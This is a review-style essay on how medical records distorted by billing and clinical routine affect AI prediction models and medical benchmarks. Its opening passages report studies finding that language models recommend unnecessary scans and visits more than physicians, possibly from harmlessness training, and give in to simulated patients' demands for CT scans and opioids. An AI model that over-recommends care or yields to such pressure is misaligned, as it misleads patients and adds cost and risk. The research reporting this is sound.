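If models had learned defensive medicine from doctors, they should recommend scans, visits and admissions that independent doctors consider unnecessary. Defensive medicine is common enough to have affected training data. Yılmaz Başer and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier surveys, which estimated that about three-quarters of physicians worldwide practise some form of it.

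Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians and five language models three questions about written cases: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The majority vote of three physicians on the original version of a case counted as the correct answer. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Overall, GPT-4o matched the majority in 91.7% of decisions, and the physicians did so in 90.5%. The physicians' figure is probably inflated because their own votes helped to form the majority.

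The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the patients' descriptions in a more emotional or more hesitant tone, or with the patient's gender changed or removed. The emotional wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, averaged across all the rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected by such rewrites.

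Models also seem more willing to agree to scans than to dangerous drugs when pressed. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a set of simulated emergency visits, models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. The paper hypothesizes that this is because training text describes the dangers of opioids vividly, while the harm from needless scans is slow and hard to see. The pressure in these simulations came from patients, not from the prospect of a lawsuit.

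*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) describes a model that prescribed two blood pressure drugs and two cholesterol drugs to a patient who did not need that combination. But some models in the same benchmark misclassified a dangerous surge in blood pressure as mild hypertension. That error does not fit the idea that models copy cautious doctors, because a doctor afraid of lawsuits would try hard to avoid it.

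The choice of reference standard can also hide defensive care. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the history and examination from real emergency notes and asked them to decide on admission, imaging and antibiotics. GPT-3.5 recommended these for most patients who had received them, and at a similarly high rate for those who had not. The study treated the decisions in the record as correct, so a scan that a doctor had ordered for legal protection counted as necessary, and a model would have had to match the doctors' defensive decisions to get a perfect score.

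None of these experiments shows why models recommend too much care. Defensive records are one possible cause. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest another, which is that developers train models to be broadly helpful and harmless rather than to weigh the costs of treatment. People rarely complain when a chatbot tells a healthy person to see a doctor, so this training could produce overcautious advice even if every medical record were accurate.

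### Training on notes that AI wrote

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran an extreme version of the feedback loop that Stummer described. They trained a language model on real clinical text and had it write synthetic text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the synthetic text, and repeated the cycle for four generations. Since each generation started from a fresh copy, the damage had to come from the data.

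After four generations of training on radiology reports, the vocabulary of the generated reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the researchers' sample. In a second experiment, the model trained on real chest X-rays paired with synthetic reports. Among X-rays with a serious abnormality, the share that the model described as having no acute findings rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so omissions caused most of this decline in safety.

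With a larger model and eye clinic notes, vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, but the growth was mostly irrelevant text. Terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Judging the notes by the variety of their vocabulary would have suggested that they were improving.

Some of the models were weak from the start. When two physicians corrected 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, they had to rewrite 57% of the text from the first model, which had learned from real summaries, and 88% in the last two generations. Some of the paper's results also conflict. By the fourth generation, the X-ray model reportedly found a collapsed lung in 95% of images and also called 95% of images normal. These conflicts make the broad pattern more believable than any single figure.

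Hospitals don't train models only on AI text, and clinicians still write notes of their own. When He and colleagues mixed real reports into the training data, the decline slowed, and it slowed more as the share of real reports rose. Adding more synthetic reports did not help. The experiment shows a risk of training without human text, but it gives little evidence of how fast models would decline in a hospital where doctors edit the drafts.

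Editing does not always remove distortion either. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI scribe drafts with the versions that clinicians finalised. Stigmatising terms appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones, because clinicians added them more often than they removed them. The researchers searched for words on a list, so the counts may include harmless uses. Even so, developers cannot rely on clinicians' review to remove this kind of language from training data.

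### Training on corrected labels

Two experiments trained the same kind of model on original and on cleaned-up labels and compared the results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which a model calculates medical risk scores from a patient's story. GPT-4 had extracted the facts behind the original labels, and in one case it had apparently confused two blood proteins, haemoglobin and albumin. Ye and colleagues had a newer model recalculate the labels and estimated that at least 27% of the originals in the test set were wrong or had no valid answer. Physicians then calculated the scores for 50 of the cases where the old and new labels disagreed most. Their answers matched the new labels in 74% of these cases and the old labels in 20%.

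The researchers then trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding answers that matched the label. The only difference was that one copy used the old labels and the other used the new ones. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 physician-labelled cases.

Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, used real records from a Dublin maternity hospital. They compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy, with a list that the diabetes team kept from laboratory results. The records showed the diagnosis for 3,388 of the 3,952 women on the list, a recording rate *s* of 0.86. The records also showed it for 771 women who were not on the list, a false recording rate *f* of 0.02. The researchers trained one model on the hospital's labels and another only on cases where the two sources agreed,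 then tested both on cases where the sources agreed.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on cleaned-up labels |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores, 50 disputed cases (accuracy) | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| Risk scores, 887 test cases (accuracy) | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| Gestational diabetes (ranking score, where guessing gives 0.5) | 0.817 | 0.817 |

Label errors clearly hurt the first model but made no measurable difference to the second. One reason is that errors were more common in the first dataset, at least 27% compared with 3.5%. Another may be the pattern of the errors. The recorded-risk formula predicts the Dublin result if *s* and *f* are roughly the same for all women, because the distortion then doesn't change the ranking of patients. Germaine and colleagues also added random errors to the training labels, and performance declined gradually as the errors increased. They caution that real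 errors may not be random.

Errors in the test labels did more damage. Germaine and colleagues trained a model on cleaned-up labels, and its average precision, a measure of how trustworthy its positive predictions are, fell from 0.450 to 0.395 when they scored the same model against the hospital's own labels.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on defensively written records and an identical model on corrected versions of the same records. The label errors that Ye and colleagues studied came from an AI model, and there is no sign that the label errors in Dublin came from fear of lawsuits. He and colleagues trained models on distorted text, but the text was written by AI. Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues changed only the input to a model that was already trained.

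A small version of the experiment looks feasible. Cohen and colleagues had AI drafts and stored notes from 3,000 real primary care visits, and Ye and colleagues needed only 4,593 training examples to produce a clear gap. Researchers could correct a few thousand notes against recordings of the visits, fine-tune one copy of a model on the original notes and another on the corrected notes, and test both on outcomes that don't depend on the note's wording, such as later laboratory results. They could not hand-correct the 180 million notes behind a model like Lang1, so the result would apply to fine-tuning but not to the much larger first stage of training.

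An experiment that feeds a model altered records would measure the effect of inaccurate notes, whatever their cause. To isolate the effect of fear of lawsuits, researchers would also need notes from clinicians who do similar work but face different legal risks.

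## Prediction models that learned clinical behaviour instead of illness

In the best-documented failures, the model learned to predict what clinicians or billing offices did, while its users wanted to know how ill the patients were. An auditor can study such a model without editing any charts, by changing the label, the inputs or the moment of prediction and checking how much accuracy remains. The audits of these failures come from the United States, and the older ones describe models that have since changed.

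### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Guerdan and colleagues measured the error rates of the algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Unequal access to care had lowered the Black patients' costs, and therefore their scores.

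This audit estimated that 47% of the enrolled patients would have been Black without the bias, instead of 18%. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. Changing the label made a smaller difference. When the researchers trained new models on the same records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The count of conditions comes from diagnosis codes, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has few of them, so the better label probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care.

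The algorithm's manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This test used past records and does not show how many health systems replaced the version they were using.

### The hour of the blood test

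Hospitals usually draw blood early in the morning so the results are ready for the ward round. A sample taken at three in the morning often means somebody is worried about the patient. To measure how much this timing matters, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006, and checked how well each test predicted survival three years later.

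For 233 of the 272 tests, having an order on file was associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result. Among the 174 tests for which timing and results could be compared, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did in 118 (68%). For example, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count at a routine hour survived longer, on average, than patients with a normal count at an unusual hour.

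These entries are accurate, and nobody wrote them with a court or an insurer in mind, but a model that uses them can still fail when routines change. If a hospital moved its morning blood round from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m., a model that had learned to treat night-time samples as a warning would overestimate the risk for every patient sampled on that round.

The Boston data are now 20 years old, but later research has found the same effect. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Part of it arose because staff tested sicker patients more often. Some developers now check for the effect. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists testing on suspicion as a source of bias and includes control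 analyses that measure how much testing patterns contribute to the model's predictions.

### Predictions from the bill alone

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform without test results, vital signs or notes. They used 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model received the patient's demographic details, the circumstances of admission and a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first calendar day, such as a heart tracing, two blood cultures or a dose of aspirin.

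The researchers compared it with a published model that used the full records of 216,221 patients. The table gives each model's AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
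| Stay of a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a particular set of tests, and the model infers her suspicion from the orders. The doctor learns nothing new from such a prediction, and it may mislead her. If a test for a dangerous condition comes back normal, she can rule the condition out, but the model may still rate the patient as high-risk because she ordered the test.

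The comparison is loose, because the two models learned from different patients and the charge model often had much less than 24 hours of data. The full record also added more than the small gaps suggest, since for death in hospital it closed over half of the distance between the charge model's score and a perfect one. Results and vital signs therefore matter, but a model has to beat a score like 0.89 before its developer can claim that it captures more about a patient than the doctors' own actions already revealed.

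### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so Epic added a model to its record software to estimate each hospital patient's risk of sepsis about every 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Both the label and the inputs of the first version of Epic's sepsis model depended on clinicians' behaviour. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes an outside researcher who audited the model as saying that Epic trained it on stays billed as sepsis and set the onset at the time when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It therefore learned to predict sepsis that a doctor had recognised and a hospital had billed, and treatment could raise a patient's score.

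*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) audited Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. The model's ranking score was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap between Epic's figures and the audit's to the more careful definition.

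Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested whether the model could predict sepsis before doctors suspected it. They took the model's highest score for each of 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They then repeated the calculation using only scores from before progressively earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

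| Predictions counted | Ranking score | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Among patients the model flagged before clinicians acted, 5% went on to have sepsis, about the same rate as in the whole hospital. An alert at that stage was therefore no better than picking a patient at random. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

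That explanation accounts for only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, with no orders among its inputs. Its ranking score fell from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before clinicians acted, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. Less information is available early in a stay, and clinicians probably act first on the patients who look most ill, which leaves the harder cases. The method may also have pushed the Epic score slightly below 0.5, because patients without sepsis may have contributed more hours of predictions and so had more chances of a high score.

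### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that each health system trains on its own patients. Its label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ damage and suspected infection, instead of a billing code. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the model through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version running silently on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

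Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores, so alerts could not have influenced what clinicians did. Across 198,494 visits, it scored 0.89 against Sepsis-3. The score was the same when they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues describe the model as maintaining its performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which fits most of their results but not the lactate result.

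The new version beat the old one on the same patients, but the improvement is smaller than a comparison of 0.47 with 0.90 implies. Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients, while the newer studies include emergency patients who went home, and it is easy to tell a patient with a sprained ankle from one with pneumonia. At Mass General Brigham, the score was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart.

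The new label still depends on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is labelled as not having it. The label may also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At one of the alert thresholds that Dutta and colleagues tested, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before onset. Clinicians reading a case probably spot sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward, but a model can warn several hours before the labelled onset and still be later than a good doctor.

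According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Moving a model to another hospital

In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Lasko and colleagues trace this problem from then to the present. Some of its causes are medical, such as different rates of disease, and others come from how each hospital records its work. Two hospitals that use the same coding system for laboratory tests may give equivalent tests different codes, so a model that depends on one hospital's code gets no data under that code at the other. A sepsis label taken from billing also transfers poorly, because hospitals and departments bill sepsis differently.

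The first Epic model was trained on data from three health organisations, and its performance varied widely elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites ranking scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier studies. Training each copy locally reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute the differences between sites mainly to their patients, because the model did better where sepsis began before or soon after arrival. They did not test the effect of coding practice.

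Models trained on sequences of codes are more exposed to differences in coding because their input is mostly codes. An early example, the charge model of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, used a sequence of up to 100 charges from each patient's first day. When trained on all patients, it predicted outcomes after a heart attack less well than a version trained only on heart attack patients. A charge for a blood thinner means something different after a heart attack than after a hip operation. The researchers suggest that doctors' differing habits also explain why such models need retraining at each institution.

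Shmatko and colleagues took Delphi-2M, a model trained on disease histories from the UK Biobank, and ran it unchanged on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark. Its predictions were somewhat less accurate there. Coding habits could explain the drop, but so could real differences between the two populations, or Biobank volunteers being healthier than average. The result is good evidence that much of what the model learned about disease carries over from one national health system to another, but weak evidence about the effects of American billing, because neither country pays for care as the United States does.

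To isolate the effect of coding, an auditor needs cases where the coding changes but patients' health does not. One is when people switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan, since Geruso and Layton found that private plans raise recorded risk. If a code-sequence model predicted a jump in disease for people who had just switched, it would be predicting the insurer's coding rather than illness. Another is when coding rules change. A developer could train a model on records from before a change, test it on records from the following year, and check whether its errors cluster in the affected diagnoses.

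### Which pressures caused the failures

Few of these failures have a single cause, but the audits give a fairly clear picture of which pressures mattered.

| Pressure on the record | Evidence from audited models |
|---|---|
| Billing | The cost algorithm predicted spending; the first Epic model learned from stays billed as sepsis |
| Ordinary workflow | The timing of laboratory orders, first-day charges, and the antibiotics among the first Epic model's inputs |
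| Concealment | None of these audits traced a model's errors to hidden harm |
| Fear of liability | None of these audits measured it |

Most of the documented failures come from using billing data as a stand-in for illness and from the ordinary routines of care. There is little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits has spoiled a working model. Neither kind of documented failure required anyone to write something false, and the cost algorithm would have been biased even if every claim had been accurate.

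Researchers have also rarely looked for liability as a source of bias. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies that tried to detect or correct bias in models built on health records. It sorts bias into six types, one of which includes coding errors, but has no separate type for defensive writing. None of the models studied was in use in a real healthcare setting.

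The workflow row may include some behaviour driven by fear of liability. A lactate test ordered because a doctor suspects sepsis leaves the same entry as one ordered to guard against a lawsuit. Medicare adds another motive, because one of its quality measures rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early. Kamran and colleagues think this encourages treatment before the diagnosis is certain. At their hospital, clinicians ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases. An audit of the stored orders can't determine which of these motives applied.

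### The case for using clinicians' behaviour

Clinicians' actions carry information about how ill their patients are. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics at a New York medical centre and its affiliates. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. The amount of data in a chart is therefore a fair measure of how ill someone is, and a model that ignored it would lose useful information.

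Whether a model that has learned clinical behaviour is useful depends on what it is used for. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues consider such models well suited to planning staff and beds, because a manager who wants to know how many patients will still be in hospital next week doesn't care whether the forecast comes from blood results or doctors' orders. It is much harder for such a model to give useful advice to the doctor who placed those orders.

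The first Epic model still had some success. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, staff saw the model's warnings for some emergency patients and gave the others usual care. Patients with warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A warning can help by making doctors act faster on what they half suspect, even if they could have noticed everything in it themselves. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that Epic has also defended the model by pointing to the 2021 audit's figures. The model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, a small gain given that the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of the hospital's patients.

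Other evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients did not get antibiotics sooner when the model was used. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once alerts began, but that study used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. If the alerts led staff to notice and code milder cases, the death rate among coded patients would have fallen even if no one's treatment had improved.

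These models are most dangerous when using their predictions would change the care they learned from. Lasko and colleagues discuss a 1997 model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die in hospital. Patients who also had asthma were less likely to die because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, so the model predicted a lower risk for them. The prediction was correct for patients who received that care, and a hospital could safely use it to estimate its death rate. But the developers also hoped the model would identify patients who could recover at home, and using it that way could have led doctors to send people with asthma home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

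Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose comparing two models, one trained only on what doctors do and the other only on direct measurements such as scans. Suppose a doctor orders a scan for a blood clot in the lungs, reads it as clear and stops treatment. The model trained on her actions would rate the patient as low-risk. If the scan model rated the risk as high, either that model was wrong or she had missed a clot, and a second look at the scan could settle which.

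## Testing AI against the medical record

The first Epic sepsis model performed much worse when outside researchers tested it against a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. More often, developers take the reference standard from the same kind of record that supplied the training labels. Such tests raise a model's score for reproducing a hospital's recording habits and lower it for finding what the staff left out.

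### A perfect score that misses 80% of the harm

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients. Care harms 100 of them, and the record shows the harm for 20, so the recording rate *s* is 0.2. Nobody records harm that did not happen. Model A flags 100 patients, of whom 80 were harmed and 16 have the harm on record. Model B flags exactly the 20 patients with recorded harm.

Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the event, and recall is the share of patients with the event whom the model flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Here it runs from 0 to 100.

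| | Scored against what happened | Scored against the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: precision | 80% | 16% |
| Model A: recall | 80% | 80% |
| Model A: F1 | 80 | 27 |
| Model B: precision | 100% | 100% |
| Model B: recall | 20% | 100% |
| Model B: F1 | 33 | 100 |

Measured against the record, Model A raises 84 false alarms, but 64 of those patients were actually harmed. A model that flagged all 100 harmed patients and nobody else would have a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33, because the record shows harm for only 20 of them. A hospital that chose by these scores would buy Model B, even though it finds only harm that staff have already recorded.

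If a model's flags are unrelated to which harms staff record, its measured precision is its true precision multiplied by *s*, so Model A's 80% becomes 16%. Measured precision would fall by the same factor for two such models, so the more precise one would still rank higher. The ranking goes wrong when one of the models has learned to predict which harms staff record.

Model A's measured recall is accurate only because the recorded harm in this example is representative of all the harm. Real hospitals report falls far more reliably than catheter infections, so a model that detected only falls would have high recall against incident reports.

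*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford test in which GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, looked for infections after surgery. The model found every infection in the reference standard and cut manual screening by 66%, but its specificity, the share of uninfected patients it did not flag, was only 69.4%. A false alarm could mean that the model misread the chart or that the reference standard missed an infection. Someone would have to re-read the flagged charts to find out which.

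### Two coding teams and the same 110 visits

Two coders can read the same note and choose different codes that are both acceptable, whereas harm either happened or did not. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026), Shing, Moriarty and colleagues at Amazon measured how much such differences in coding affect test scores. They compared two teams that had independently coded the same 110 visits from ACI-Bench, a public set of visit notes. On average, 73% of the codes that either team chose for a visit were chosen by both.

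Two clinical coders then audited every code. They judged 202 of one team's 225 codes defensible and 197 of the other's 228. After the researchers removed the indefensible codes, agreement rose only to 77%. For one visit, the teams gave a patient's constipation different codes. One team also coded the patient's quadriplegia, and the other coded a missing COVID-19 vaccination. An auditor considered all four codes defensible, yet a model that reproduced one team's list exactly would score zero against the other's.

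At 73% agreement, either team would get an average F1 of at most about 84 if graded against the other's codes. A model that scores 84 on such a test may already code as well as a professional.

Shing and colleagues call the systematic part of the disagreement coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They described it with ten scales from 1 to 5, one of which runs from coding only the patient's main complaint to coding every problem in the record. For each data source, a language model read up to 150 visits with their codes and scored the style, and the researchers averaged the scores into a profile. They then added a description of the profile to the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, which coded other visits from the same source without retraining.

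The table gives the model's F1 score for diagnosis codes. As a control, the researchers also described the two extremes, one with every scale set to 1 and the other with every scale set to 5.

| Source of the notes and codes | No style given | Matching style | Most sparing style | Most expansive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
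| ACI-Bench, one team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| ACI-Bench, the other team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| MIMIC-IV hospital stays | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

The matching style raised the score on all four outpatient sources, by up to 26 points. The most expansive style lowered it everywhere, by 10 to 21 points. In the notes from several hospitals, coders had recorded very little beyond the main complaint, so telling the model to code as little as possible raised its score there from 28.8 to 51.1. Much of the original shortfall came from the model coding more than the local coders did, so someone who saw only the 28.8 might wrongly conclude that the model could not code.

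Matching gave no gain on MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston dataset MIMIC-III, although the model still responded to the extreme styles. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales can't describe hospital stays, which average 14.5 codes, because they developed the scales on outpatient visits with about 2.3. Another possible reason is that MIMIC's coders worked from the full inpatient record, while the model read only the discharge summary, and a description of style can't replace evidence missing from the text.

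Style also accounted for much of the difference between coding methods. Average scores for four ways of prompting the model ranged from 39 to 49 without a style and from 52 to 56 with one. PLM-ICD, an older model trained on MIMIC-IV's own codes, scored 50.1 on MIMIC-IV, slightly above all four methods, but 11.4 on the notes from several hospitals. Some of that drop is due to the switch from discharge summaries to clinic notes, but the model had also learned one hospital's standard for a complete list of codes.

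The ten scales miss some differences between coders. The two ACI-Bench teams had almost identical profiles, although they disagreed on about a quarter of their codes. A bigger limitation is that a higher F1 here means the model better imitates the people who wrote the answers. If a hospital codes heart failure in patients who don't have it, a model that matches its style will do the same and score higher. Shing and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor documented only as probable, are close to the limit of what the rules allow.

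The study also does not try to explain what causes the styles. It cites the finding that private Medicare plans have higher risk scores only as evidence that coding varies between settings. Payment, training or local convention could each explain some of the variation. The study therefore can't show whether a more expansive style reflects fuller or inflated coding.

### Where medical benchmarks get their answers

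A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. Recorded diagnoses are the cheapest source of answers, because hospitals have already paid coders to produce them. In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a model receives measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and must decide whether the patient has a given diagnosis. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the diagnosis codes linked to the stay. If a patient developed pneumonia on the fifth day and coders recorded it, a model that correctly found no sign of pneumonia on the first day would be marked wrong.

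Many coding tests take their correct answers from MIMIC-IV. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, tested systems on 150 of its discharge summaries. PLM-ICD had the best F1 on common codes, at 66, but scored only 23 on rare ones, where a system built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56. The researchers caution that some coded conditions do not appear in the notes. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) calls MIMIC-IV unsuitable as a reliable benchmark because hospital coders relied on notes that the public dataset leaves out. A model that coded only what it could find in the text would lose points for each coded condition missing from the notes.

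*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of 154,834 emergency encounters, tries to fix this. A language model judges whether the evidence available at admission supports each recorded diagnosis fully, partly or not at all, so that researchers can score other models only on supported diagnoses. This removes false entries and so reduces *f*. It does not change *s*, because a diagnosis that nobody recorded is never checked, and a model that proposes it still gets no credit.

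Other tests treat the clinician's own note or decision as the correct answer. Cohen and colleagues scored AI drafts against the stored note, and the test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on emergency notes treated the doctors' orders as correct. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a specialist reads a patient's record and sends written advice to the primary care doctor. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, so the tasks don't rely only on the original specialist's opinion. The best of 12 models completed 46% of them.

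Some answers in PhysicianBench still depend on diagnosis codes. In one kind of check, a program calculates a patient's stroke risk score from age, sex and coded diagnoses, and compares it with the score the model reports. Heart failure adds a point. If a patient's record wrongly included a code for heart failure and the reviewing physicians missed the error, a model that noticed it and left out the point would fail the check.

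Some tests use a new expert panel's judgment of the case instead of the recorded answer. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, for which physicians wrote a separate scoring guide for each of 525 questions from clinicians. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 29 physicians rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions in 100 consultation cases, with three ratings per action. Potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Scoring a model only against what the original doctor did would miss any omission that the model shared with the doctor.

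Experts can also grade harm directly. *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters* compared how experts and six models graded complications after liver and bile duct surgery in 650 cases. The models read only the discharge letters, so they could not find a complication that the surgeon had left out.

Test answers can also come from guideline rules, which avoids copying a doctor's decision. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applied rules from textbooks and guidelines to the records of 976 pregnancies to produce 1,500 questions. The best of 17 models answered 79.1% correctly when given only the relevant facts and 68.7% when it had to find them in the full history. The answers still depend on what the treating doctor wrote down. If she never recorded a high blood pressure reading, the rule would produce the answer for a healthy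 woman.

### What happens when experts judge the answers again

*ClinicalBench* (2026) is a set of questions about MIMIC-IV patients. An emergency physician reviewed its reference answers for 241 records and rated 44% fully correct, 29.5% wrong and 19.5% in need of revision. Software had taken phrases such as "history of" to mean that a condition was over, though doctors also use them for conditions a patient still has. It had also confused drugs ordered in hospital with those prescribed at discharge, and none of the 31 answers about changes was fully correct. When the automatic scoring wrongly failed a model's answer, the reference answer was at fault 63% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because only one physician reviewed the answers, but a benchmark with anything like this error rate can't measure accuracy well.

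Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% when Ye and colleagues graded them against the original answers of the risk-score test MedCalc-Bench. The same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers. Errors in a reference standard can therefore make models look much less accurate than they are, although these errors did not come from clinicians' records.

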